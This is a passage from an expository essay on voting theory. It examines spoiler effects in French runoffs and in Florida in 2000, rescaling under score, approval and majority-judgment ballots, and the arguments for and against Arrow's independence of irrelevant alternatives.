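The third candidate's share is the sum of the last two figures, 14.7% of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud call the third candidate's voters "loyal" if they would otherwise have voted for nobody, and "switchers" if they would have voted for one of the top two. At least 3.7 of the 14.7 points are loyal voters, because that many people would otherwise have cast blank ballots when they could have voted for one of the top two. At most 7.8 points are loyal, and the number is lower if some of the extra turnout came from supporters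 of the top two who voted because the contest was closer. So between 25% and 53% of the third candidate's voters are loyal, and the rest are switchers.

Voters who switch to a third candidate hurt the rival most like that candidate. In the 2017 figures, when the third candidate stood to the right of both rivals, the nearer rival lost 4.9 points and the other lost 1.6. When the third candidate stood to the left of both, the losses were 7.5 and 2.0. An attraction effect would have helped the nearer rival, so if there was one, vote-splitting outweighed it.

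According to Pons and colleagues, the third candidate's presence causes the nearer rival to lose in 19.2% of French runoffs where the three candidates belonged to different camps, the third stood to one side of both rivals, and first-round results gave the third little chance. Only 453 of the 7,257 runoffs had three candidates, so the figure doesn't describe French elections in general. Within this group of races, though, one in five is a lot, and the defeated candidate would have beaten either rival head to head.

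Many of the switchers probably knew their candidate was unlikely to win, but cared more about supporting their favourite than about stopping the candidate they liked least. Pons and Tricaud looked at races where the third candidate's camp had trailed each of the other two by at least ten points in the first round. Voters had seen those results a week earlier, yet the top two still lost 7.7 points between them, about as much as elsewhere. No third candidate in this group finished first or second.

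Each French ballot names one candidate, so nobody can recount the ballots with the third candidate removed. The two-way runoffs serve as the new vote instead. They can't show what would have happened if the third candidate had never run, because people in both groups had already considered that candidate, as in the experiments by Hedgcock and colleagues.

Voters also respond to the order in which candidates finish the first round. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, found that candidates who come first in the first round are more likely to stay in and win than those who come second, and that the gap between second and third is even larger. This is partly because allied parties use the ranking to decide who withdraws, and voters use it to decide whom to unite behind. Some people also like to vote for the winner, so they may switch from B to A because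 C has pushed B down the first-round ranking, even if they think no better of A and aren't trying to influence the result.

### When a candidate withdraws and the voters stay home

In France's 2024 parliamentary election, the far-right National Rally led the first round with 33.35% of the vote. International IDEA's *France* (2024) reports that other parties then withdrew 221 candidates to avoid three-way runoffs, and that the National Rally finished third in seats.

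The withdrawals didn't simply hand votes over to the remaining candidate. Two days before the runoffs, the polling firm behind Elabe's *Les Français et les élections legislatives* (2024) published what people said they would do if their own side had no candidate against the National Rally:

| Voters | Their choice | Vote against the National Rally | Abstain | Vote for the National Rally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
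| Centrist Ensemble | Left or National Rally | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Left-wing New Popular Front | Ensemble or National Rally | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Left-wing New Popular Front | Conservative or National Rally | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Suppose a constituency's three-way race would give the National Rally 40 votes, the left 35 and Ensemble 25. If Ensemble withdraws and its voters do what they told Elabe they would, half of them abstain. The left rises to 43 and the National Rally to 44.5, so the National Rally wins either way. If the abstainers instead voted in the same proportions as Ensemble's other voters, the left would win 51 to 49. Whether Ensemble's candidate is a spoiler here therefore depends on the voters who would abstain.

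### Florida in 2000

Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Nader, the Green Party candidate, got 97,488 votes there. To win, Gore needed a net gain of 538 votes from Nader's supporters, about 0.55% of them. The ballots recorded only one choice for president, so researchers have looked for other ways to find out whether Gore would have gained those votes if Nader had not run.

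One way to find out is to ask voters. A national exit poll in 2000 asked people how they would have voted if Bush and Gore had been the only candidates. Burden reports that 47.7% of Nader's voters chose Gore, 21.9% chose Bush, and 30.5% said they would not have voted for president. If Florida's Nader voters had done the same, Gore would have gained about 25,000 votes on Bush. This assumes that they resembled Nader voters nationwide and that people could predict their own behaviour. The sample was also small, with only 264 Nader voters giving a valid answer (Herron and Lewis 2006, *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*).

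Instead of asking voters, Herron and Lewis used electronic records of about three million ballots from ten Florida counties, which show how each Nader voter voted in the other races that day. In their simpler method, they matched Nader voters with other voters in the same county who had voted the same way in three statewide races. For example, if 60% of a county's voters who backed two Democrats and one Republican in those races chose Gore over Bush, they assigned 60% of the Nader voters with the same record to Gore. In their main method, they used all the contested partisan races and many of the others to place groups of voters on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They then divided the Nader voters at each point between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as the other voters there.

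The methods assigned Gore between 57.5% and 61% of the Nader vote. Nader's supporters were less Democratic than their reputation suggests. In the three statewide races, 18% of them voted for all three Democrats and 15% for all three Republicans, whereas 58% of Gore's voters backed all three Democrats. Because the ten counties lean Democratic, Herron and Lewis treat 60% as the upper limit on Gore's statewide share of the Nader vote.

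Gore gains more than 10,000 votes from the 48,238 Nader voters in the ten counties. For Bush to have still won, the remaining 49,000 or so Nader voters would have had to favour him by about 60 to 40. This seems unlikely, since Gore got a majority of Nader's voters even in the most Republican of the ten counties.

The ballot method has two weak points. It assumes that Nader voters who voted like typical Democrats in other races would have preferred Gore as often as other such voters did, although Nader attracted people who disliked the major candidates. It also assumes that all Nader's voters would have turned out without him. Herron and Lewis doubt the exit-poll respondents who said they would have stayed home, because Nader's voters took part in the other races about as much as everyone else did. But people already in the booth may fill in the rest of the ballot even if they wouldn't have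 come just to vote in those races. Turnout hardly affects the answer, though, because with a 60–40 split in Gore's favor, he would have gained enough votes if only 3 in every 100 Nader voters had shown up.

A third approach is to interview the same people repeatedly through the campaign. *The Dynamics of Voter Decision Making Among Minor-Party Supporters* (Hillygus, 2007) did this with a panel of 29,000 Americans. Of those who had supported Nader at any point, 28% voted for him, 26% voted for Gore, 11% voted for Bush, and 28% didn't vote. About 70% of Bush's supporters and 68% of Gore's stayed with their candidate.

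Much of this desertion looks tactical. Hillygus estimates that Democrats who supported Nader had a 59% chance of still backing him at the next interview in states safe for one major party, and a 36% chance in competitive states. The gap also appeared in states where Nader never campaigned, which suggests it didn't arise only because his supporters heard more about the candidates in competitive states. Among former Nader supporters who voted for Gore, 30% said they were voting against another candidate, compared with 13% of people who had backed Gore all along.

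The panel doesn't show what the remaining Nader voters would have done without him. We can't assume they would have split 26 to 11 for Gore, as the deserters did, because the two groups differed. In competitive states, supporters who thought neither Bush nor Gore was a strong leader were much more likely to stay with Nader. Democrats were more likely to leave, which may help explain why Herron and Lewis found so few committed Democrats among the Floridians who voted for him.

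| Study | Evidence | Nader's voters without Nader | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | National exit poll | 48% Gore, 22% Bush, 30% neither | People can predict their own behaviour, and Florida resembles the country |
| Herron and Lewis | Ballots from ten Florida counties | At most 60% Gore, at least 40% Bush | Everyone still votes, and votes in other races reveal the choice between Gore and Bush |
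| Hillygus | Repeated interviews | No direct estimate | Deserters would have to resemble those who stayed |

Burden concludes that Gore would almost certainly have won Florida without Nader, and so do Herron and Lewis. That is probably right, but it assumes that everyone else would have voted as they did. In the exit poll, 2.4% of Gore's voters said they would have chosen Bush in a two-way race, and 1.4% of Bush's voters said they would have chosen Gore. These shares are tiny, but the groups are almost twenty times as large as Nader's. If we take every answer literally, Bush's lead among the respondents grows from 0.4 points to 0.7 when Nader and the other minor candidates are removed. Some of the people who switched probably misread the question, since someone who prefers Gore to Bush has no tactical reason to switch when Nader leaves. But the margin in Florida was 537 votes, so even small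 changes among the major candidates' supporters matter.

The same goes for minor candidates other than Nader. Herron and Lewis list James Harris of the Socialist Workers Party among those who could have decided the election, though at least 550 of his 562 voters would have had to choose Gore. Gore lost more votes to Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party. Palm Beach County's confusing "butterfly" ballot led people who wanted Gore to vote for Buchanan by mistake, and Herron and Lewis estimate that Gore's net loss was at least 2,176 votes. Buchanan's presence changed these votes without changing anyone's preference or giving anyone a tactical reason to switch.

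### How much of this to blame on the rule

Under plurality, a Nader supporter in Florida who preferred Gore to Bush had to choose between supporting Nader and helping Gore. To test whether the rule affected her vote, we can keep the candidates and her preferences the same and imagine a rule under which supporting Nader can't hurt Gore. If she would then vote differently, the plurality rule is at least partly responsible for how she voted. Hillygus compared states and found that Nader's supporters were more likely to leave him where their votes could matter. Because the candidates were the same everywhere, this shows that people respond to such incentives.

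A voting rule can therefore still be at fault when tactical voting hides a reversal, even from the recount test. Under plurality, 10 of Rubio's supporters had to misstate their favourite and guess correctly who could win. A theorem connects a rule's failures of independence to the opportunities it gives tactical voters.

Expressive voters are partly responsible. Switchers in French runoffs know that their candidate is likely to lose, and they could prevent the result they like least, as other people in the same position do. But a ranked ballot would let switchers record their preference between the top two while still ranking their favourite first, so the reversals they cause are due mainly to the rule.

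Loyal voters stay home when their candidate isn't running, and no voting rule can count people who don't vote. Switching from plurality to pairwise majority would therefore do nothing in an election without that candidate. If the candidate does run and the ballot is ranked, loyal voters might add a second choice or leave it blank, as many of Palin's supporters did in Alaska. If a reversal happens because these voters come and go with their candidate, the cause is who votes, and the result can change even though everyone's preferences and the counting rule stay the same.

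## Ballots with grades, where the rule passes and voters may not

On a score ballot, each voter grades every candidate, and removing a losing candidate from the completed ballots never changes the winner. But voters may grade A and B differently when C is running, even if they like A and B as much as before. This is called rescaling, and it can change whether A or B wins, even though removing C from the completed ballots would not.

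### Why the count ignores the other candidates

Score voting, also called range voting or evaluative voting, adds up each candidate's grades and elects the candidate with the highest total. Approval voting is the two-grade case, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Median rules order each candidate's grades from best to worst and take the middle one. The best-known median rule is majority judgment, designed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Its grades are words such as "Good" and "Poor", and it has a method for breaking ties between candidates with the same median.

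Arrow's condition needs restating for graded ballots, because grades contain more than a ranking. A voter who gives A 10 and B 8 ranks them the same way as one who gives A 10 and B 0. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, if each voter's grades for A and B are the same in two profiles, the group must order A and B the same way in both. This is easier to meet than the original, which applies whenever each voter's ranking of A and B is the same in both profiles, even if the grades differ.

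Adding scores, counting approvals and taking the median all meet the restated condition because each candidate's result depends only on that candidate's own grades, so C's grades cannot affect how A compares with B. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, proved something close to the reverse. They considered methods that give each candidate a final grade, treat all voters and all candidates alike, and respond sensibly to unanimous or improved grades. Such a method can be independent of other candidates only if it applies one formula, such as the mean or the median, to each candidate's own grades.

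Totals and medians can't form a cycle either, so these rules escape Arrow's theorem in its restated form. In exchange, they may overrule a majority even when only two candidates are running. *In elections, irrelevant alternatives provide relevant data* (2017) uses the argument about majority cycles to show that any rule that reduces to majority rule in a two-way race must sometimes fail a recount. It lists majority judgment and range voting as the only major rules that don't reduce to majority rule. The list omits approval voting, which makes sense if voters in a two-way race approve only the candidate they prefer.

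In 1951 Arrow argued that it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's, which is why his framework admits only rankings. He later came to see grades as a real alternative. In the Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, from 2012, he described voters sorting candidates into three or four classes, such as good and very good, and said this "changes the nature of voting". He was talking about how much a ballot can record, so the remark doesn't settle whether a voter who calls A "good" would still do so after C withdrew.

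### Sixty voters who stretch the scale

Suppose 100 voters grade three candidates from 0 to 10. Sixty of them dislike C and give A 10, B 8 and C 0. The other 40 give B 10 and A 0. B wins with 60 × 8 + 40 × 10 = 880 points to A's 600. C can't get more than 400, even if all 40 also give C 10.

Now C withdraws and everyone votes again. The 60 no longer need the bottom of the scale for C, so they stretch their grades to 10 for A and 0 for B. The 40 vote as before, and A wins 600 to 400. No voter has changed their order of A and B, and the rule is the same.

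If the 60 had kept their scale fixed, B would have won again by 880 to 600, as in a recount without C. The full count and the recount agree but the fresh vote differs, so the voters caused the reversal. With score ballots, a recount can only lead to this conclusion because it keeps the original grades, so passing the test doesn't show how voters would have graded a shorter list.

The 60 lost the first vote because each graded A only 2 points above B, 120 in all, while the 40 each graded B 10 points above A, 400 in all. If 36 of the 60 lower B's grade to 0, A wins by 600 to 592, even if the other 24 keep it at 8.

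The same voters can produce a reversal under approval voting. With C running, the 60 approve both A and B to keep C out, and without C they approve only A. The median behaves differently:

| Rule | Full count with C | Recount without C | Fresh vote without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | B 880, A 600 | B 880, A 600 | A 600, B 400 |
| Approval voting | B 100, A 60 | B 100, A 60 | A 60, B 40 |
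| Median grade | A 10, B 8 | A 10, B 8 | A 10, B 0 |

A wins every time under the median because more than half the voters give A the top grade whether or not C is running. But rescaling can reverse a median result as well, for example when C has supporters of their own:

| Voters | A | B | C | A after C withdraws | B after C withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
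| 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 4 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

C's 30 supporters like A slightly better than B. Once C is gone, they give A the top grade and B the bottom one, and A overtakes B.

If every voter in a two-way race gives one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade, all three rules elect the majority's choice. Majority cycles can then cause reversals in a fresh vote, as they do under ranked rules. Grades therefore guarantee consistent results across lists of candidates only if voters keep their grades fixed.

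Suppose the election office, rather than the voters, stretched the grades on every ballot before counting, so that the highest became 10 and the lowest 0. Striking C from the 60 ballots would then turn B's 8 into a 0, and A would win the recount by 600 to 400. The arithmetic is the same as when voters stretch their own grades, but the rule now fails the recount test because the stretching is part of the rule.

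Whether this example violates Arrow's condition also depends on which version we use. The original condition is violated, because every voter ranks A and B the same way in both votes and the group's order still changes. The restated condition doesn't apply, because the 60 changed B's grade. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object to a similar gap in theories that add up people's well-being. These theories can't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. Likewise, the 60 lower grades for B look the same whether those voters have turned against B or merely started using the numbers differently.

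### Judging each candidate alone

Balinski and Laraki think voters will keep their grades fixed if the ballot asks the right question in the right language. They compare voters with wine judges, who may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. In their account, a grade is a message about the candidate, not a measure of how happy the voter would be with the result.

Balinski and Laraki's main example, in *Election by Majority Judgment* (2011), is Jacques Chirac, the conservative who won the French presidency in 2002. Many socialists detested him but were delighted to see him crush the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen, so their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on his opponent. Balinski and Laraki argue that these voters could still have graded him "Acceptable" or "Good" whether he faced Le Pen, the socialist Lionel Jospin or both.

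Majority judgment would therefore avoid the reversal in the worked example because the 60 would have no reason to change B's grade. Balinski and Laraki don't extend this defence to number scales. They think undefined numbers get their meaning only from how voters use them to influence the result, so voters compare candidates and Arrow's problem returns. On this point they agree with the critics of score voting.

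An experiment in Orsay, a suburb of Paris, tested verbal grades on the day of the first round of the 2007 presidential election. After voting officially, 1,752 of the 2,360 voters in three precincts also graded what kind of president each of the 12 candidates would be, all things considered, using six grades from "Excellent" to "to Reject". The centrist François Bayrou finished first in the grading, although he had come third in the official vote in those precincts, behind the socialist Ségolène Royal and the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy.

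Balinski and Laraki's evidence for a shared language is that each grade appeared about as often in one precinct as in the other two. In each precinct, the average ballot had 0.7 "Excellent" grades and between 4.3 and 4.8 "to Reject" grades. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a strict voter who likes the candidates and a lenient voter who doesn't can give the same number of "Excellent" grades while meaning different things by the word. Everyone also graded the same 12 candidates, so the figures can't show whether the grades would have stayed the same with 11.

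### When voters mean different things by the same grade

In *Grading in Groups* (2016), Morreau shows how much depends on a common understanding of grades. Two teachers each mark one test taken by both Jack and Jill. Mr. Easy gives a B for any score from 60% up to the threshold for an A. Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and gives a D for scores as high as 65%.

| | Mr. Easy's test | Ms. Measly's test | Average score |
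|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, a B | 88%, a B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, a B | 64%, a D | 76.5% |

Jill has worse grades than Jack but better scores from the teachers. Someone who sees only the grades will choose Jack without knowing that the scores favour Jill.

Morreau then takes the extreme case in which each grader may draw the lines between grades anywhere, independently of the others, and nobody knows where. Two sets of grades that imply the same rankings carry the same information, because some choice of thresholds will make either set fit any underlying opinions that the other fits. One grader's "Excellent" and "Poor" might reflect a much smaller difference in opinion than another's "Excellent" and "Very Good". Grades therefore add nothing to rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again. With at least three candidates whom the graders might rank in any order, no way of combining grades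 that meets the usual requirements is sure to match the graders' collective opinion. This holds however the collective opinion is defined, provided the definition itself meets the independence condition.

By contrast, Morreau shows that a reliable rule can exist if everyone has the same known thresholds. Real electorates are somewhere in between. Morreau doubts that voters in countries as large and diverse as India or the United States share an understanding of words like "Good", and points out that nobody can train them as one trains a jury. But he allows that strict and lenient graders might cancel each other out in a large electorate.

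Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, replies that other ballots are no better. Of two voters who rank a candidate first, one may think the candidate excellent and the other mediocre, so two grades of "Excellent" have more in common than two first places. He also cites Morreau (2021), who found that a majority-grade method is more likely than plurality to identify the correct decision. This is a good defence of grades as a source of information, but it doesn't show that voters' grades stay the same when the list of candidates changes.

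Morreau's problem is separate from rescaling. Strict and lenient voters cause no reversal if each sticks to their own standard, because their grades for A and B will be the same with or without C. Morreau thinks that left-wing voters' underlying opinion of Chirac probably stayed much the same whoever else was running. In the worked example, the 60 voters agree on what the numbers mean in each vote, but they all change that meaning in the same way between votes, so their changes don't cancel out.

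His result explains what goes wrong in that example. If a voter's thresholds can move from one vote to the next, "A 10, B 8" and "A 10, B 0" may express the same opinion. Score voting still gives the second ballot five times as much weight in the contest between A and B.

### The pull of a two-way race

That difference in weight gives a voter a reason to use the whole scale when only two candidates are left. With C in the race, lowering B from 8 to 0 helps A but also makes it easier for C to beat B. Without C, that risk is gone, so anyone who prefers A, however slightly, gets the most influence by giving A the top grade and B the bottom one.

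Voters could also stretch their grades without a tactical purpose. Someone may understand 10 as "the best of these" and 0 as "the worst of these". Olympic judges have well-defined criteria that discourage this, but in *Eric Maskin on Range Voting* Maskin doubts that voters have such criteria.

Balinski and Laraki reply that most voters would rather grade according to their convictions, particularly when they are asked to judge each candidate. The Orsay ballots give this some support, since only 52% of voters gave any candidate "Excellent". But these ballots had no effect on who became president, and Balinski and Laraki accept that some people would have voted tactically if the ballots had counted.

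Balinski and Laraki also argue that using the median limits the effect of exaggerated grades. Under score voting, any voter who hasn't yet used the ends of the scale can gain by exaggerating. Under majority judgment, exaggeration helps only if it moves a grade across a candidate's median. In Orsay, 32.9% of voters graded Royal above Bayrou, and both had a median of "Good". More than a quarter of these voters had already put Royal above "Good" and Bayrou below it, so exaggerating could not help her. Balinski and Laraki calculated that Bayrou would have stayed ahead even if 38% of the voters who could still help Royal had exaggerated.

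In Orsay's 12th precinct, with 573 valid ballots, Royal finished first. She and Bayrou both had a median of "Good", but 42.4% of voters graded her above that and only 40.8% graded him above it, which broke the tie in her favour. She still wins if we strike the other ten candidates from these ballots. Yet when Balinski and Laraki used the same ballots to estimate a head-to-head vote, Bayrou beat her by 53.5% to 46.5%. If the other ten had withdrawn, and every voter with a preference between the two had given one the top grade and the other the bottom grade, Bayrou would have won without anyone changing their mind about either candidate.

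Having several grades reduces the pressure to stretch. A voter who dislikes both finalists can grade one "Poor" and the other "to Reject", which records a preference without pretending to like either. Under approval voting, the same voter can express this preference only by approving somebody they dislike.

### What French voters have done with graded ballots

Most of the field evidence comes from France, where researchers have set up experimental polling stations next to the official ones on the day of the presidential first round:

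| Election | Where | Ballot | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Orsay and Gy-les-Nonains | Approve any of 16 candidates | 2,597 |
| 2007 | Illkirch, Louvigny and Cigné | Approve any of 12 candidates, and also grade each 0, 1 or 2 | 2,836 |
| 2007 | Orsay | Six verbal grades for 12 candidates | 1,752 |
| 2012 | Three cities | Number scales of different lengths, some with a negative grade | 2,340 |

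The 2012 experiment shows that grades depend on the scale. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, to which about 5,000 voters were invited and which used four scales: 0 and 1; −1, 0 and 1; 0, 1 and 2; and 0 to 20. If voters merely translated their grades from one scale to another, they would give every candidate exactly one point less on the −1 to 1 scale than on the 0 to 2 scale, and the order of the candidates would be the same on both.

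Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, found that simple arithmetic could not convert grades on one scale into grades on another, although voters' rankings of the candidates were not inconsistent. A negative grade carries a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, confirmed this with an experiment during the 2017 election, finding that adding a negative grade hurts polarizing candidates.

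These findings make it harder to believe that voters have a fixed grade in mind for each candidate and write it down. Voters can keep the candidates in the same order and still give them grades that lead to a different result. But the findings come from changing the scale, and a voter who reacts strongly to a minus sign might still ignore the arrival of a minor candidate.

The best evidence on changes in the list of candidates is indirect and comes from comparing the approval experiments of 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the average voter approved 3.15 of 16 candidates, or 19.7%. In 2007 the average was 2.33 of 12, or 19.4%. Balinski and Laraki find it implausible that a fifth of the candidates are acceptable whoever is running. They conclude that voters were partly comparing candidates with one another, and that approval voting, at least with ballots like these, can therefore produce reversals when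 a candidate drops out. But the two groups of voters lived in different places and had different candidates and instructions, so the close match could be a coincidence.

Balinski and Laraki also used the verbal grades from Orsay to work out how voters decide whom to approve. Approving everyone graded "Very Good" or better would have given 1.94 approvals per ballot in 2007, approving everyone graded "Good" or better would have given 3.44, and approving only one's highest-graded candidates would have given 1.64. The actual average was 2.33. The best fit, at 2.26, assumed that people approve everyone they grade "Very Good" or better or, if they grade nobody that high, whoever has their highest grade.

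A voter who follows this mixed rule can change which candidates she approves without changing her opinion of any of them. Suppose she considers C "Very Good", A "Good" and B "Poor". With C running, she approves only C. If C withdraws, A becomes her best option and she approves A, although she still considers A only "Good". However, the mixed rule is only a guess that fits one average, and the grades and approvals come from different people.

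The 2002 runoff suggests how approvals might change when the list of candidates shrinks. In the first round, 36.5% of participants approved Chirac and 14.6% approved Le Pen. On 64% of the ballots, voters approved both men or, far more often, neither. Two weeks later, Chirac beat Le Pen in the same precincts by 89.3% to 10.7%. Most of the people who had approved neither clearly had a preference that their approvals had not recorded. In a two-way approval vote, many of them would have had good reason to approve Chirac. The runoff was an ordinary vote for one name, so we can't tell how many would have done so.

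For the same reason, the verbal grades' success in predicting the 2007 runoff doesn't show that grades are stable. Balinski and Laraki assumed that everyone would vote for whichever finalist they had graded higher, and split the ties evenly. This predicted 52.3% for Royal in the three Orsay precincts, where she got 51.3%. Voters therefore seem to have kept their order of the two finalists when the ten other candidates were removed. But a voter who had graded the finalists "Good" and "Acceptable" cast the same runoff vote as one who had graded them "Excellent" and "to Reject".

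No voters in these experiments graded A and B both with and without C. A test that had them do so would distinguish rescaling from the changes of preference found in the decoy experiments. If a voter's order of A and B stays the same but the gap between their grades widens when C is gone, the voter has rescaled, whereas if the order flips, C has changed the voter's preference. The grades would also need to affect something the voters care about, because otherwise they would have no reason to exaggerate.

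## Deciding whether a reversal caused by the rule is a fault

If a recount shows that the voting rule caused a reversal, whether that is a fault depends on how good the case for Arrow's condition is. Someone who thinks every voting rule should meet the condition will call the reversal a fault, because the group's order of A and B depended on what voters thought of C. Someone who thinks opinions of C can be relevant will want to know more before calling it one.

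The idea behind the condition is older than Arrow. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, trace it to Condorcet, who complained in 1788 that the Borda count uses votes comparing Peter or Paul with Jack to judge between Peter and Paul. Many people find this immediately convincing. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have said surprisingly little to justify the condition since Arrow published his theorem, and the political theorist Gerry Mackie considers it "not adequately justified in the abstract".

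### Preferences nobody can observe

In 1963 Arrow argued that judgments about what is good for society should rest on behaviour that others can observe. Ideally, we can observe how people rank the available alternatives, but not how they rank those that society can't have. Davies (2010), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Experimental Tests of Preference Aggregation*, quotes him as calling the independence condition "stricter than desirable" in 1967. Arrow still defended it on practical grounds, because without it a rule might require limitless information about unavailable options.

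Bengt Hansson pointed out in 1973 that Arrow's argument seems to concern one given list of available alternatives, while his condition covers every list. Mackie illustrates the difference with the American election of 2000. Whether the country preferred Gore to Bush shouldn't depend on how people ranked either man against Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But the condition also excludes how people ranked the two against Nader, even though he was on the ballot and voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others.

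Arrow's argument therefore supports local counting, in which officials ignore candidates who aren't on the ballot and use everything voters have said about those who are. The local Borda count does this. Observability is no reason to object when a losing candidate on the ballot affects the result.

### A change that no voter made

Another defence of the condition is that it helps a group justify a reversal to the losing side. If the group moves from preferring A to preferring B, A's supporters can ask who changed their mind. Under a rule that meets the condition, at least one voter must have changed how they order A and B. The Borda count can reverse the group's preference even if nobody did, because a few voters now rank C lower.

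The economist Ian Little rejected this kind of demand in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, the new collective ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This would be a good reply if we were judging a single decision, but people choose a voting rule before they know the votes, so they have to compare what the rule would do with different sets of ballots. Critics of the condition can say instead that the voters did change, because they now prefer A less strongly. The main dispute is over whether a voter's ranking can show that.

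Patty and Penn (2019) side with Arrow in *A defense of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Their earlier book chapter, *Social Choice Defended*, answers two criticisms of impossibility theorems like Arrow's. The first is that the theorems' conditions are unfounded as standards for good collective choices, and the second is that real elections are so unlikely to produce the conflict Arrow predicted that the theorems don't matter. Even if the second criticism is right, it doesn't help someone judge a reversal that has already happened, since a reversal can be rare and still be a fault.

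### Two objections to spoilers

Maskin thinks the best justification for the condition is that it prevents spoilers and vote splitting, but he also thinks it is stricter than it needs to be for that purpose. He gives an example in which 55% of voters always rank y, x, z. The other 45% prefer x to y throughout, but they move z:

| Ranking of the 45% | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z | Borda winner |
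|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x |
| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y |

No voter has changed the order of x and y, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's condition. Maskin replies that z isn't splitting anyone's vote, because nobody ranks z first. He calls a candidate a spoiler if the result between the others changes when some voters move that candidate from the bottom of their ballots to the top and change nothing else. Under the Borda count, x and y each lose one point on each of those ballots, so the gap between them stays the same. The Borda count therefore has no spoilers in Maskin's sense, and it also meets the weaker independence condition he proposes in place of Arrow's.

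But z is a spoiler in the ordinary sense of a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. If we remove z from the ballots in the first row, y beats x by 55 to 45. In that row, a majority of voters also rank y first, and every voter ranks z below x.

Whether this is a fault depends on what people dislike about spoilers. They may dislike that some voters' preferences between the two leading candidates don't count, as happened to Rubio's supporters under plurality. The Borda count doesn't have this problem, since every ballot helps either x or y against the other. Or they may think that a candidate who can't win should never affect who does, in which case z's effect on the result is as objectionable as Rubio's.

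### Independence and tactical voting

The condition also limits tactical voting. Suppose three people choose among four candidates by the Borda count, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places. Two of them rank x, y, z, w, and the third ranks y, x, z, w. If all three vote honestly, x wins with 11 points to y's 10. But the third voter can submit the ranking y, z, w, x. Then x drops to 9 points and y wins with 10, although two of the three voters prefer x.

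The third voter ranks y above x on both ballots and succeeds only by moving z and w. This couldn't work under a rule that meets Arrow's condition, because the group's order of x and y would depend only on how each voter orders those two. Suppose the rule also ranks all the candidates, elects the top one, and never lowers y relative to x because a voter has raised y. Then a voter who prefers y to x can't turn a win for x into a win for y by voting dishonestly. An honest ballot already puts y above x, and reversing that order can't help y.

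By Arrow's theorem, no acceptable rule of this kind works on every profile. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 published the corresponding result for tactical voting. If a rule accepts any rankings and always picks a single winner, and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter is a dictator or some voter will sometimes gain by lying. Proofs of the theorem systematically connect these opportunities to failures of independence. The political scientist Iain McLean concludes that voting rules ought to satisfy independence, because without it "you have gross manipulability".

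The trouble with this argument is that it applies to every ranked rule in use. Plurality also breaks the condition and rewards tactical voting, as Nader's supporters knew. We can't tell from the theorem which rule is worse. Pairwise majority comes closest to being an exception, as Miller noted, but it can produce cycles. Maskin thinks grades are worse than rankings in this respect, because voters can gain by exaggerating their grades even in a two-way race, where they would have no reason to lie about a ranking.

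Tactical voting also has little to do with whether a result would be fair if everyone were honest. Ambuehl and Bernheim note that Borda was mainly concerned with fairness among honest voters, and is said to have described his rule as intended for honest men. His rule may give the right answer for honest ballots and still be a poor choice for an election in which parties tell supporters to put their strongest rival last. To judge a particular reversal, we need to ask whether the people who put C between A and B had something to gain by it.

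### What a candidate in the middle reveals

Maskin objects to Arrow's condition mainly because it stops a rule from using evidence about preference intensity. In his example, 45% of voters first rank z between x and y and later rank z below both. He thinks the first ranking suggests a larger gap between x and y than the second.

Borda had made a similar argument in 1781. If a voter ranks A, B, C, he said, we have no reason to think the voter places B nearer to A than to C, so we should treat the two steps as equal. Maskin needs a weaker assumption. He imagines an outside observer who can see a voter's ranking but not the utilities behind it. The utility u(x) measures how much the voter values x. The observer treats u(x), u(y) and u(z) as random draws from some unknown joint distribution. The distribution must be exchangeable, which means swapping the candidates' names doesn't change the probabilities.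 For example, utilities of 10 for x, 6 for y and 1 for z are as likely as 1 for x, 10 for y and 6 for z.

From this Maskin derives an inequality, in which E means the average the observer should expect:

E[ |u(x) − u(y)| when z is between x and y ] > E[ |u(x) − u(y)| when z is not between them ]

To see why, take a voter who prefers x to y and any three utility levels r > t > s. There are three ways to assign these levels that put x above y:

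| Position of z | u(x) | u(y) | u(z) | Gap between x and y | Gap if the levels are 10, 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between x and y | r | s | t | r − s | 9 |
| Below both | r | t | s | r − t | 4 |
| Above both | t | s | r | t − s | 5 |

Exchangeability makes the three rows equally likely. The gap is larger in the top row than in the middle row because t > s, and larger than in the bottom row because r > t. This is true for any three levels, and each set of levels has the same weight in all three averages, so it is also true of the averages. The same argument, with x and y swapped, applies to a voter who prefers y to x.

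In the table, the top gap is the sum of the other two, so on average the gap between x and y is twice as large when z is between them as when it is not. The Borda count gives the same ratio. On ballots that rank x above y, it puts x two points ahead if z is between them and one point ahead otherwise. The match is imperfect because the Borda count treats the gap as equal whether z is above both or below both, while Maskin notes that the observer can't tell which of these gaps is larger.

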